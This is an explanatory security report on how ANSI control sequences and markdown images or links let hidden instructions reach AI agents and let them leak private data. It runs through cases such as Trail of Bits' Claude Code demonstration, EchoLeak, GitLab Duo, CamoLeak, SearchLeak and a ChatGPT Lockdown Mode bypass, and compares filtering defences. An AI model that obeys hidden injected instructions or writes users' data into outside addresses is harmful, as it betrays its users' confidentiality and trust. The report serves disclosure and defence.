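Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code in April 2025. Its *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reports that this version did not filter control sequences from an MCP server at all, in either tool descriptions or tool output.

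The main demonstration used a fake tool that supplied information about the user's computers. Its description included an instruction to call the tool before answering any question about programming or computing, supposedly to comply with company rules. The tool returned a few sentences about the user's Windows, Linux and Mac machines. One sentence named a server from which the Windows machine had to download Python software, and a colour sequence made that sentence invisible to the user. The user saw an ordinary tool result with a gap in it, but the model received the hidden sentence and repeated its advice when the user later asked a question.

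In this demonstration, the control sequence was in the tool's output, although later summaries, including the one in *mcp vulnerability catalog*, place it in the tool's description. The description was plain text and would probably have looked suspicious to anybody who read it. The colour trick depended on the user's settings. It made the text white and left the background at its default, which Trail of Bits took to be white in most terminals. On a dark background, which many programmers use, the sentence would have been easy to read.

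Trail of Bits also published sample texts for three other kinds of concealment:

- Cursor movements that place harmless text over an instruction. The sample replaced a command for leaking the user's settings with a report that a security scan had found no problems.
- Erase commands that clear the screen after an instruction. This can hide much more text than a colour change.
- Links whose visible text names a different site from the one they open.

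It showed the model's response only for the colour demonstration, so the evidence for the other demonstrations is weaker. The terminal effects are well established, however, and there is little reason to think that a model would treat an instruction differently because a cursor movement follows it. Unlike the other samples, the link sample targets the user instead of the model. The model can read both addresses and could in principle notice that they differ.

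Trail of Bits considered the attack especially useful against programmers. Someone who attacks Claude Code knows that the user is probably a developer, and a backdoor in a developer's project can reach everyone who installs that project.

It advised developers of agent tools never to pass raw tool output to the terminal. The simplest method it proposed was to replace every escape character with a placeholder. It also advised users to read a tool's description and code in an editor, where unusual characters are visible, and organisations to decide which MCP servers their staff may use. For MCP as a whole, it recommended standard filtering libraries, guidance for terminal programs and automatic detection of suspicious formatting. At the end of March 2026, according to *mcp vulnerability catalog*, MCP still did not require anyone to remove control characters.

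Trail of Bits justified the placeholder by saying that every escape sequence modern terminals recognise starts with the escape character. That is almost right, but Leadbeater had found in 2023 that some terminals also accept single-character C1 controls. Bright Security advises removing those too.

Three months later, Trail of Bits released mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between an agent tool and an MCP server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes an optional setting that replaces the escape character with the letters "ESC". The user then sees the same text that the model receives, including any sentence that the escape sequence would have hidden. The model can still obey that sentence, but the user may notice it. The program checks only messages from an MCP server, so it doesn't protect against sequences in folder names or in the output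 of commands that the agent runs itself.

The test covered only one early version of Claude Code, so it can't show how the product behaves now. It is still the clearest published demonstration that a hidden tool result can steer an agent in a real product. Rehberger's demonstrations, in which the model wrote the sequences, used a small program built for the purpose.

### Tool titles in OpenClaw

In the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-35651, tool titles could carry control sequences into approval prompts and permission logs, according to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), which reproduces the advisory of 29 March 2026. An approval prompt is unreliable if control sequences can alter how it is displayed.

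The flaw affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. The advisory's text gives 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, but its machine-readable data gives 2026.3.28. A vulnerability scanner that uses the data may therefore flag a version as vulnerable when the text describes it as fixed. Users can install 2026.3.28 or later, which is fixed according to both.

OpenClaw's developers changed the program to clean tool titles before any other part of it uses them. This protects the prompts, the logs and any display they add later. They also widened an existing filter to remove complete CSI sequences.

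The second change suggests that OpenClaw was already removing some, but not all, control sequences when the flaw was found. A partial filter can be risky because developers may assume it solves the problem. The advisory doesn't mention OSC sequences, which include those that create links and write to the clipboard, so it's unclear how complete the new filter is.

### The link feature in Claude HUD

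Claude HUD is a plugin that shows session information, such as the project folder and Git branch, in Claude Code's status line. Users can fill this line with the output of any script or command. The plugin used OSC 8 to turn the folder and branch names into clickable links, and this feature was the entry point for CVE-2026-47090.

A short sequence marks the end of the address in an OSC 8 link. Claude HUD inserted the folder's path into the link unchanged, so a path containing that sequence ended the address early, and the terminal interpreted the rest of the path as new text and commands. Windows Terminal had a similar flaw, in which a quotation mark in a folder's name ended the name early.

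NVD's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) lists the possible effects as changed colours, forged text and clipboard writes. An attacker who controlled the address of the project's Git server could also point the branch link to their own server, though the user had to click it. Katriel Moses, who found the flaw, notes in *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) that the injected sequences take effect each time the plugin refreshes its display. A folder's name can stay on screen for the whole session, whereas a tool result normally appears once and scrolls away.

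Moses reported the flaw privately on 19 April 2026, and the plugin's developer, Jarrod Watts, merged a fix three days later. The fix has three parts:

- The plugin removes control characters, including the C1 controls, from the values it displays. It also removes the Unicode characters that reverse the direction of text.
- It creates a link only if the address is a secure web address or a local file. Otherwise it shows plain text.
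- It encodes the branch name before making it part of a web address.

This is more thorough than replacing the escape character alone, and the plugin can still create its own links because it cleans the values first.

The developer had to apply the same care to later features, because each new piece of information on a status line is another possible entry point for control sequences. Version 0.6.0, from July 2026, added an option to show the entire folder path. NewReleases' *github jarrodwatts/claude-hud v0.6.0* lists the removal of control characters from that path as a security change. In August, the plugin began to sanitize the names it shows when an MCP server has an error, according to NewReleases' *github jarrodwatts/claude-hud v0.7.0*.

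The same flaw also occurs in software other than agents. In August 2026, MITRE published entries for three programs that customize the command prompt: Oh My Posh, powerlevel10k and Bash-it. Oh My Posh displayed folder names and Git information without removing control characters, and the other two did the same with values from project files. In all three, a user could trigger the flaw just by entering a folder.

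### Low scores and high privileges

All of these flaws have low or medium severity scores. Some entries have scores from two versions of the rating system, CVSS 3.1 and CVSS 4.0.

| Program | Source of the outside text | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Tool titles | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude HUD | Folder path, branch address | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Oh My Posh | Folder names, Git information | 6.1 | none given |
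| powerlevel10k | Version number in a project file | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Bash-it | Python version in a project file | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Hex | Package information | none given | 2.3 |

CVSS scores are a poor way to rank these two flaws. Claude HUD's score is slightly higher than OpenClaw's in the older version of CVSS but less than half as high in CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the flawed program separately from harm to other systems. The OpenClaw rating in NVD's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) is based on slight harm to the program and none to other systems, while the rating in MITRE's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks* (2026) is based on no harm to the program and slight harm to other systems. In both cases, outside text reaches a terminal and misleads whoever reads it.

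Claude HUD's rating also seems too low. It is for an attack that requires some existing access to the user's computer and active participation by the user. But in Moses's example, the user only has to open a project in a folder that the attacker has named, and a stranger could supply that folder as a download. The false text then appears without a click. Oh My Posh had a very similar flaw, and its score of 6.1 is for an attack that requires no prior access.

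None of these ratings seems to include what an agent might do after reading a hidden instruction. Leaving this out is arguably reasonable, because prompt injection is a separate weakness and a model that obeys a hidden sentence would probably obey a visible one. The display flaw only makes the attack harder to notice, so attributing all the damage to it would exaggerate its importance.

However, the user's ability to notice problems matters more when the agent has more power. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* describes the command-line version of Claude Code as having full shell access with the user's permissions and, by default, no sandbox to limit what its commands can reach. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that coding agents combine the developer's privileges with plugins, project files and package suggestions from strangers. A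 misleading line in an ordinary log viewer can at worst lead a person to a bad decision, but in an agent's session it may hide the instruction behind a command that the agent is about to run.

External services can let an agent act beyond the user's computer. For example, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of GitHub's MCP server may give its tools access to all their projects, private and public, when a task needs only one. The agency recommends limiting each server's access to what it needs. This reduces the harm from a hidden instruction even if the display fails to reveal it.

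The NSA also advises treating every tool's output as untrusted and checking it before it is "processed or displayed". Its list of checks includes length limits, forbidden keywords and signs of prompt injection, but not control characters, so a developer could follow the whole list and still print an escape sequence from a tool.

A low score therefore fairly describes the display flaw, but it is a poor reason for the developer of an agent tool to postpone the fix, especially since the fix is usually small. The fix is urgent because of what agents can do, not because of known attacks. CISA recorded no exploitation of the Claude HUD flaw in its May 2026 assessment.

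## Markdown that loads or links to outside addresses

Even if an agent tool removes every control character from its output, the text can still put the user at risk when a markdown renderer displays it. A few brackets and an exclamation mark can make the renderer load an image from any server on the internet, and the request for that image can carry private data.

### Images, links and raw HTML

A markdown image consists of a description and a web address. The renderer turns it into an HTML image element, and the browser requests the picture as soon as it displays the page. Email marketers use such requests to find out who has opened a message.

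A request for an image includes the image's address, and the end of an address can hold almost any text. Search engines, for example, put a user's search terms there. If a model writes an image address that ends with a customer's name, the server receives the name with the request and normally keeps it in its log, even if there is no image at that address.

An outsider therefore only has to put instructions where the model will read them. The model collects private text and writes it into the image's address, and the browser sends it. In 2024 Willison wrote that a chat interface has this flaw if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays markdown images. His rule assumes that the interface loads images from anywhere and that the model sometimes follows an outsider's instructions.

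A markdown link, like a terminal link, can hide its address behind other words. Usually nothing happens until the reader clicks. But *Trust No AI* points out that Slack, Discord and Teams automatically request linked pages to show previews, so a link posted there can leak data without a click. The paper also describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant put private data into a link as invisible characters, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

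Some renderers also accept raw HTML inside markdown. Developers usually run this HTML through a sanitizer, which removes dangerous elements. Sanitizers mainly aim to stop scripts, and DOMPurify, a widely used one, leaves images, forms and links in place by default. A sanitized page can therefore still leak data through an image, even if it is safe from hostile scripts.

Other embedded formats can load images too. The code editor Cursor displayed diagrams written in Mermaid, a text notation, and these diagrams could contain image addresses. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists this flaw as CVE-2025-54132.

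### The chatbots of 2023

Roman Samoilenko and Johann Rehberger independently discovered the image flaw in ChatGPT in spring 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. For the attack to work, the user had to paste text from the attacker's website or ask ChatGPT to summarise a hostile page. In April 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) reported that Samoilenko's version used a single-pixel image.

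Rehberger found the same flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could answer questions about the page open in the user's browser. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that instructions in a comment or advertisement on the page could steal other data from it. In the demonstration, the leak did not begin until a couple of exchanges after the model had read the instructions, so the user had little reason to connect the two.

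Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft announced a fix on 15 June. At least part of the fix was a content security policy, a set of rules a website sends to the browser to limit where a page can load content from. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four Microsoft addresses.

OpenAI took longer. Rehberger (2024), in *New Important Instructions*, lists seven products with the image flaw. By November 2023 the vendors of six had fixed it, including Anthropic, Google and Discord, but ChatGPT's entry still read "won't fix". OpenAI introduced its first protection that December. Vendors chose quite different repairs:

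| Product | Repair | In place by |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Content security policy | June 2023 |
| Azure AI Playground | Changes the punctuation so that no image appears | September 2023 |
| ChatGPT | Checks each image address before loading it | December 2023 |
| Writer.com | Displays no images or clickable links | December 2023 |
| Amazon Q for Business | Outputs no links | January 2024 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Blocks images from untrusted addresses | June 2024 |

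According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, the Azure fix seems to consist of one extra space. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Writer.com did not at first accept the leak as a security vulnerability. The last two rows come from Willison's notes on the individual flaws.

ChatGPT's repair was the least complete, and small amounts of data could still leak. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called it "a bit weird" because the web page checked each image address with OpenAI's server instead of simply blocking outside images. Rehberger tested 36 very similar addresses on one server, and nine passed, though they did not appear any safer than the rest.

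The check also ran only in the web version, so the iPhone app remained vulnerable. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger suggested running it on the server, which would protect every version, and limiting the number of images in a reply. The Mac app that OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked the check. By then ChatGPT could remember information between conversations, and Rehberger showed that a hostile page could plant instructions in this memory that made ChatGPT leak the user's later conversations.

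### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

The email contained instructions. When the employee asked Copilot about a topic that the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved it along with internal material. The model then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information it could find into an image address, which the browser requested. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything, although the victim does have to ask Copilot a question.

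Microsoft had several safeguards, and all of them failed. A classifier meant to detect prompt injection did not recognise the email as an attack. A filter for outside links and images missed some of them. The content security policy blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that passed them on to other servers. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email could prevent that. Ravia knew of no setting or precaution that customers could have used to protect themselves.

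*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and published its advisory on 11 June. Nobody found evidence of real attacks. The paper also reports that Copilot now removes some links and embedded images from outside material before the model reads it. This can only partly help, because a model can write a new image address from instructions in plain English, just as it can write a new control sequence.

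Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral go further and call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, which is hard to accept because Rehberger had demonstrated this on Bing Chat two years earlier. Ravia argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or could leak only limited data. With EchoLeak, the attacker needed only the victim's email address.

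### GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat

GitLab Duo is the AI assistant built into GitLab, which programmers use to store and review code. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, describes how hidden instructions in a public project could make Duo leak code from a private one. Duo could read whatever the person asking the question could read, which might include confidential reports of unfixed security flaws.

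Duo displayed each reply line by line while the model was still writing it. The page therefore had to interpret the beginning of a reply before the rest arrived, and could treat text as live HTML too early. Duo used the HTML sanitizer DOMPurify, but it let the image through.

Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab changed Duo so that it no longer displays HTML images or forms that point outside gitlab.com. Legit Security writes that GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but Techzine reports that GitLab did not regard the other prompt injection risks as a security issue. The display change matters more than a fix for the prompt injection, because no known method reliably prevents prompt injection.

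GitHub's assistant had a similar flaw despite a stricter design. GitHub's content security policy blocks images from addresses that GitHub doesn't own. Project pages show outside images through GitHub's image proxy, a server that fetches each image and passes it to the reader. GitHub adds a cryptographic signature to the image's address when it processes a page, and the proxy rejects any address without a valid signature. A model can't produce these signatures, so it should not be able to put new data into an address.

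In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security nevertheless extracted private code and security reports through the proxy. A signature proves that GitHub created an address, but a request for that address can still reveal information. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6. GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the first press coverage to 8 October.

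Rehberger published more cases that August, roughly one flaw in an AI tool each day. The coding agents Devin and Google Jules both leaked data through markdown images. According to Willison, an alarming number of vendors had not fixed the flaws within the 90 or 120 days that researchers customarily allow. For most of the unfixed flaws, it seemed that a fix would have made the product much less useful. That is a weak excuse for leaving the image flaw unfixed, because a coding agent can do most of its work without displaying images from untrusted servers.

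### The cases of 2026

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated part of that address as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines can contain login codes. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) also lists meeting details and company files as at risk, though the published example takes only a subject line.

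Microsoft neutralized HTML in Copilot's replies only once a reply was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. GitLab Duo had been vulnerable for much the same reason more than a year earlier. As in EchoLeak, Copilot's content security policy also allowed a Microsoft service that would contact other servers.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and rated it critical but scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

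In the same month, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. The security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT's preview of HTML pages. Markdown code blocks normally show code as plain text, but ChatGPT could also run the HTML in them, inside a sandbox meant to isolate it from the rest of the app. A page in the preview could open a window that was not subject to the sandbox's restrictions.

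The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in the desktop app's preview could leak a conversation without a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. A week before Check Point published it, Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview that could let an attacker take over a user's account if the user opened a shared conversation and clicked the preview once. Running a stranger's HTML is a much larger risk than loading a picture, and Lockdown Mode did not fully protect against it.

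The newest case is ReLeak, three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato AI Labs disclosed on 3 December 2026. The same team found EchoLeak under a previous owner. As in EchoLeak, an unread email contained the instructions. In one attack, the data left in an image address and reached the attacker through a Microsoft service, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The other two used a link to a saved file and code that Copilot ran.

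*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and that Cato knew of no real attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) misleadingly calls ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims, although the attacks were research. Both outlets rely on the same BleepingComputer article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

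Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The image attack supports their view, because Microsoft had already fixed two leaks in which an image request went through one of its own services, and a third then turned up in the same product family.

### Where the defences fall short

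Refusing to load remote images is the most dependable defence, because the browser then makes no request. Users lose charts and photographs from other sites, a tradeoff GitHub accepted after its proxy failed. But the defence has to cover every part of a product that can load an image, and vendors have overlooked some, such as Cursor's diagrams and ChatGPT's mobile and Mac apps.

A list of allowed addresses lets useful images load but is hard to draw up safely. In August 2025 Rehberger showed that ChatGPT's list included a cloud storage service where anybody could rent space and read the log of incoming requests. Even an address with a trustworthy owner can be unsafe if it hosts a service that fetches other addresses on request, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The longer the list, the harder it is to rule this out. Bing Chat's list had four entries in 2023, while the one Ravia found in Microsoft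 365 Copilot had almost 30, several of them covering whole families of addresses. Taler advises companies to check their lists for services that fetch any address a user supplies.

The browser enforces a content security policy, so the policy can stop an image that a markdown filter has missed, and it did stop the simplest version of EchoLeak. Outsiders can also read the policy and find mistakes in it, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's address check. But its protection depends on which addresses it allows, and it controls only the browser's own requests, so it can't stop an allowed server from contacting the attacker's server.

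Image proxies hide the reader's network address from the outside server, so the server can't identify who is viewing the image. But the proxy still passes on any data in the image address. A proxy that fetches any address therefore doesn't prevent these leaks, and may even serve as the relay an attacker needs. GitHub's signatures largely, but not completely, fixed this problem.

A program can show a link's full address and ask the user before opening it. This works well if the address is short and obviously unfamiliar, but badly if private data appears in it as a long string of meaningless characters or as characters the user can't see. SearchLeak began with a link to a real Microsoft site, so a user who checked the site's name would have found nothing wrong. Asking before loading every image isn't practical either, because users would soon approve the requests without reading them.

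All of these checks have to happen before the display renders the markdown. Taler recommends treating a reply as untrusted while it is still arriving and sanitizing it at the moment of display. A company that shows replies word by word can't wait until a reply is complete to sanitize it.

### Compared with terminals

Like terminals, markdown renderers are vulnerable to untrusted text and can show a person something different from what the model reads.

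*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test of a commercial assistant that repairs reported bugs. A project's owner read a bug report on GitHub, then tagged it to start the assistant. Markdown can hide text from the formatted view, so the owner could see a harmless report while the assistant read hidden instructions in the source. The assistant's developers had argued that tagging a report meant consenting to everything the assistant then did. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary.

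Removing escape characters doesn't stop a markdown image, because it contains none. A filter also can't remove every bracket and exclamation mark without ruining ordinary text. Markdown has several ways to write the same link, so a filter that searches the text has to recognise every form the renderer accepts. The file viewer `less` had a related problem when it and the terminal interpreted the end of a link differently. It is safer to check images and links after the renderer has identified them and before the browser loads anything. GitLab's fix checks the HTML elements in this way.

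The likely harm also differs. *Trust No AI* treats markdown images as a threat to confidentiality and terminal control sequences mainly as a threat to integrity, since they let somebody tamper with what the user sees. This fits most of the published cases. Browsers routinely make network requests, whereas Apple's Terminal is unusual in making one just because it displays text. However, a markdown image can't type a command into a shell.

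Fixes also reach users of web products faster than users of terminals. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for all its customers at once, whereas people who use a flawed terminal stay exposed until they install a new version. Similar flaws have still returned to web products.

### Markdown links in a terminal

A terminal program can include its own markdown renderer, for example to show a model's headings in bold. If the program also makes markdown links clickable in the terminal, it has to write an OSC 8 sequence for each one. So the program may add escape characters to a reply that contained only printable characters.

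The program needs to filter the reply for control characters before this conversion, but the address may still contain private data or lead to a different site from the one named in the visible text. The program should also accept only the types of address it means to support, as Claude HUD now does. The simplest alternative is to print the full address as text, so the user can see where a link leads before copying it.

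Some terminals can display images. If a program downloaded every image in a model's reply to show it there, it would recreate the leak that web chat products have spent years fixing. A content security policy would not help because it applies to browsers, so the program itself would have to refuse the download.

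## Ways to neutralize output, and whose job it is

A program that prints outside text can strip the control sequences, show them as visible characters, allow only those on an approved list, or run them on a virtual screen and redraw the result. Done properly, each method can keep a clipboard write from reaching the terminal. The methods differ in how much useful output they spoil and how much evidence of an attack they leave.

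### Four methods on one coloured line

A command that prints "error: disk full" with the first word in red sends a colour code before that word and another after it to restore the default. In caret notation, where `^[` stands for the escape character, the line is `^[[31merror^[[0m: disk full`.

| Method | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| None | error: disk full, with "error" in red |
| Stripping | error: disk full, all in the default colour |
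| Showing sequences visibly | `^[[31merror^[[0m: disk full` |
| Allowing only colours | error: disk full, with "error" in red |
| Virtual screen | error: disk full, with "error" in red, using colour codes that the program wrote itself |

Stripping deletes each control sequence whole, so the filter has to know where every kind of sequence ends. A cruder filter that deletes only the escape character is harder to get wrong, but it leaves stray codes on the screen, as in `[31merror[0m: disk full`.

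Stripping control sequences spoils output that relies on colour, such as a comparison of two texts that marks deleted words only in red. It makes white words on a white background readable and preserves text that cursor movements would have covered, although the lines may be jumbled. But the reader can't see that somebody tried to hide this text. Stripping a link also deletes its address, so nobody can tell from the screen where it led.

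Caret notation writes each control character as a caret followed by the character 64 places later in ASCII. Escape is number 27, so it becomes `^[`, because the left square bracket is number 91. The terminal displays the sequence as text instead of executing it, so the reader can see what was there. Embrace The Red recommends caret notation as the default for a language model's output, with raw output as an option, and provides functions for it in Python and Go.

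Showing control characters as visible text makes output harder to read. A page of coloured test results fills up with codes, and a progress bar that redraws itself a hundred times becomes a hundred pieces of text. The GNU version of `cat -v` also converts every byte above 127, so À appears as `M-CM-^@`. The conversion also loses a little evidence, because a literal `^[` in the original text looks the same as a converted escape character.

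*escaping terminal control characters* (Nurpmeso, 2024) points out that Unicode has had separate symbols for the ASCII control characters since 1993. Unlike caret notation, which writes escape as `^[`, these symbols avoid confusion with real carets, but anyone who copies the text gets the symbol instead of the original character. The Linux command `ps`, which lists running programs, prints a question mark in place of a control character, so the reader can tell that something was there but not what it was.

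A program that allows only listed sequences might pass on simple colour codes, for example, and strip all other sequences or show them as visible text. Sequences the developer has never heard of therefore don't get through. Web products do much the same when they load images only from approved addresses. MITRE's entry for CWE-150 recommends accepting known good input and warns against relying exclusively on a search for bad input.

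This method breaks progress bars and anything else that moves the cursor. It also doesn't stop tricks that need only colour. Trail of Bits hid its sentence from Claude Code's user with a colour command, and a list that permitted every colour would have let that command through. A stricter list could permit a few text colours and refuse background changes and concealed text, but the program often doesn't know the user's background colour, so a permitted text colour might still match it. The program should also restore the default colours after each piece of outside text, or a colour that the text leaves switched on will carry over into the program's own messages.

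With a virtual screen, the program keeps a grid in memory with one cell for each position on the screen. It applies the outside text's sequences to this grid, then draws the grid with its own codes. tmux and the similar program `screen` work this way. According to a discussion on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug-tracking site, `screen` needs a record of how every cell looks so that it can scroll, disconnect from one terminal and reconnect to another.

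A virtual screen displays progress bars correctly. If an agent tool gives outside text its own area of the window, cursor movements can overwrite other outside text but not the tool's permission requests. However, this method destroys the most evidence, because overwritten words disappear from the grid, and `screen` stores the fact that a cell is bold but not which command made it bold. The split view therefore remains: the model reads text that the user never sees.

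A virtual screen also needs a complete terminal parser, which can have flaws. In *Terminal escape sequences*, Zalewski (2015) reported three GNU `screen` bugs found by another researcher. Zalewski suspected that flaws allowing command injection were fairly rare but expected "plenty" of memory faults, because few people had audited this kind of code.

Showing control characters as visible text seems best for permission requests, because the user needs to know exactly what they are approving, and a file name or tool title has little need for colour. For long command output, a list of allowed colours or a virtual screen is more practical, provided that the user can also open the original with its control characters visible.

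### Why filters fall short

Replacing only the escape character, as Trail of Bits recommends, misses the 8-bit C1 controls that some terminals accept. Felker (2015), in *s/party/hack like it's 1999*, explains how these controls survive in UTF-8. A terminal should convert bytes into characters before it looks for commands. UTF-8 can represent each C1 control as a valid two-byte character, which the terminal recognises after the conversion, so a filter that only checks for valid UTF-8 will let these controls through.

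Hardly any program uses C1 control characters. In GNOME's *Remove C1 support?*, a developer of VTE, the library behind GNOME Terminal and many other terminals, recalls adding C1 support at one person's request and calls it a mistake, partly because it makes filtering harder. The filter has to check the locale, the setting for the user's language and character encoding, and a wrong setting can let a dangerous character through.

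Leadbeater's 2023 list of terminals may be partly out of date. kitty's *The text sizing protocol* now specifies that a terminal should discard control characters outside ASCII, which include the C1 controls. But a filter should still remove C1 controls, because a program can rarely determine which terminal its user has and removing them has almost no downside.

The Linux command `wall` writes a message to the terminals of everyone logged in. From 2023, its filter used the sender's locale to decide which characters were printable. Jakub Wilk found that a sender could choose a locale in which dangerous bytes counted as ordinary letters, although the recipient's terminal might treat them as commands. He saw no good way to fix this in `wall` itself and wanted terminals to drop support for C1 control characters.

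In *CVE-2024-28085*, Solar Designer (2024), a pseudonymous security specialist at Openwall, disagreed in part and suggested that `wall` refuse every byte in both control ranges except tabs and newlines, at least when it runs with special privileges. This rule would be simple and would not depend on the locale, but it would block many accented letters, because UTF-8 uses the same bytes for them.

Two programs writing to the same terminal at the same time can also create a control sequence together, because one program's bytes can arrive in the middle of the other's character. Felker showed that fragments of two harmless characters can combine into a C1 control, even when each program prints only valid, printable text. Felker saw no reasonable way to fix this in the programs and recommended that terminals stop accepting C1 controls. Solar Designer added that even plain ASCII text can change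 the effect of a control sequence it interrupts. An agent tool that runs several commands at once can reduce this risk by collecting their output and writing to the terminal from one place.

Lists of forbidden characters fail when the developer forgets one. NVD's *CVE-2023-39150 Detail* attributes ConEmu's second title flaw to an incomplete fix of this kind. In 2003, Michael Jennings considered a wider rule for Eterm that would have removed every character with a code below 32 from the title, including the one ConEmu's developer later missed. The terminal foot now accepts a new window title only if it consists of printable characters, so its developers don't have to list the bad ones.

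Filters can also miss whole families of control sequences. Programmers see colour codes all the time, so a filter may match only those and let through cursor movements, clipboard writes, links and status requests. OpenClaw's developers had to widen such a filter to cover complete CSI sequences.

Deno runs JavaScript programs and asks the user before it lets one read a file or start another program. GitLab's *CVE-2023-28446* (2023) describes how a hostile program could clear the first two lines of such a prompt and replace them, because Deno didn't filter the names it displayed. Deno's developers then stripped control sequences from the prompt.

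The stripping led to a second flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-m4pq-fv2w-6hrw* (2024) rates at 8.8. A hostile program could request a file path with a malformed sequence in the middle. A CSI sequence can contain dots and slashes, so the filter removed part of the path along with the sequence. The user saw a path in the temporary files folder, but Deno gave the program access to a system file. This appears to be the unnamed JavaScript case in MITRE's list.

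Deno's filter kept control sequences from reaching the terminal, as intended. The mistake was to show the user one path and act on another. Replacing the control characters with visible ones would have kept the whole path on the screen. Deno could also have rejected any path that contained a control character, which would inconvenience very few people.

MITRE advises programs to decode their input before checking it and never to decode it twice. For example, a tool that searches a JSON message for escape characters before decoding it will find none. The check is safest immediately before display, after every other step that could change the text.

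### Who should neutralize the text

In his paper for Digital Defense, Moore argued for making the terminal responsible. He called it the "ideal solution" to sanitize all data before displaying it, but users can't count on every tool to do this. He therefore wanted terminals to switch off by default any feature that gives displayed text access to files or the command line.

Moore had good evidence that other programs were unreliable. Almost every network service that used the standard Unix logging system passed on remote text without removing escape characters, leaving that to the logging program. The standard BSD logging programs removed them, but syslog-ng and several commercial systems did not.

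Many terminal developers followed Moore's advice on title reporting. A 2015 survey on oss-sec tested 15 terminals on Fedora Linux and found none still vulnerable. Many of them used VTE, which answers the request with a fixed title. VTE's developers wrote in a code comment that the real title "should NEVER be reported" and cited Moore's paper. Programs that expect a reply still get one, but an outsider no longer controls its contents. However, developers of newer terminals, including Ghostty, repeated the original mistake.

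Jennings replied to Moore's paper on the mailing list where Digital Defense had announced it, calling it a "cop-out" to leave out features for fear of getting them wrong. He said Eterm would continue to favour flexibility over minimalism, and its developer would fix mistakes quickly. The terminal SecureCRT, by contrast, had avoided the main attacks partly because it emulated only the minimum it needed.

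Jennings still switched off title reporting. In the second exchange with Moore of Digital Defense, Jennings explained that removing control characters from the title wouldn't stop the fake request to press Enter, and that a novice might obey it without understanding anything else on the line. Jennings wondered where social engineering ends and the user's ignorance begins, but knew of no program that used title reporting, so removing it was an easy choice.

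Eterm's developers found a better compromise for the sequence that ran commands. The terminal could still start a program, but only from a key press or menu item that the user had configured. Users lose very little, because such a feature doesn't need to be triggered by displayed text.

Solar Designer (2024), in *escaping terminal control characters*, agrees that terminals should drop truly dangerous commands but notes that they must keep basic ones such as cursor movement. Moore's argument is therefore convincing for echoback and file access but not for misleading displays.

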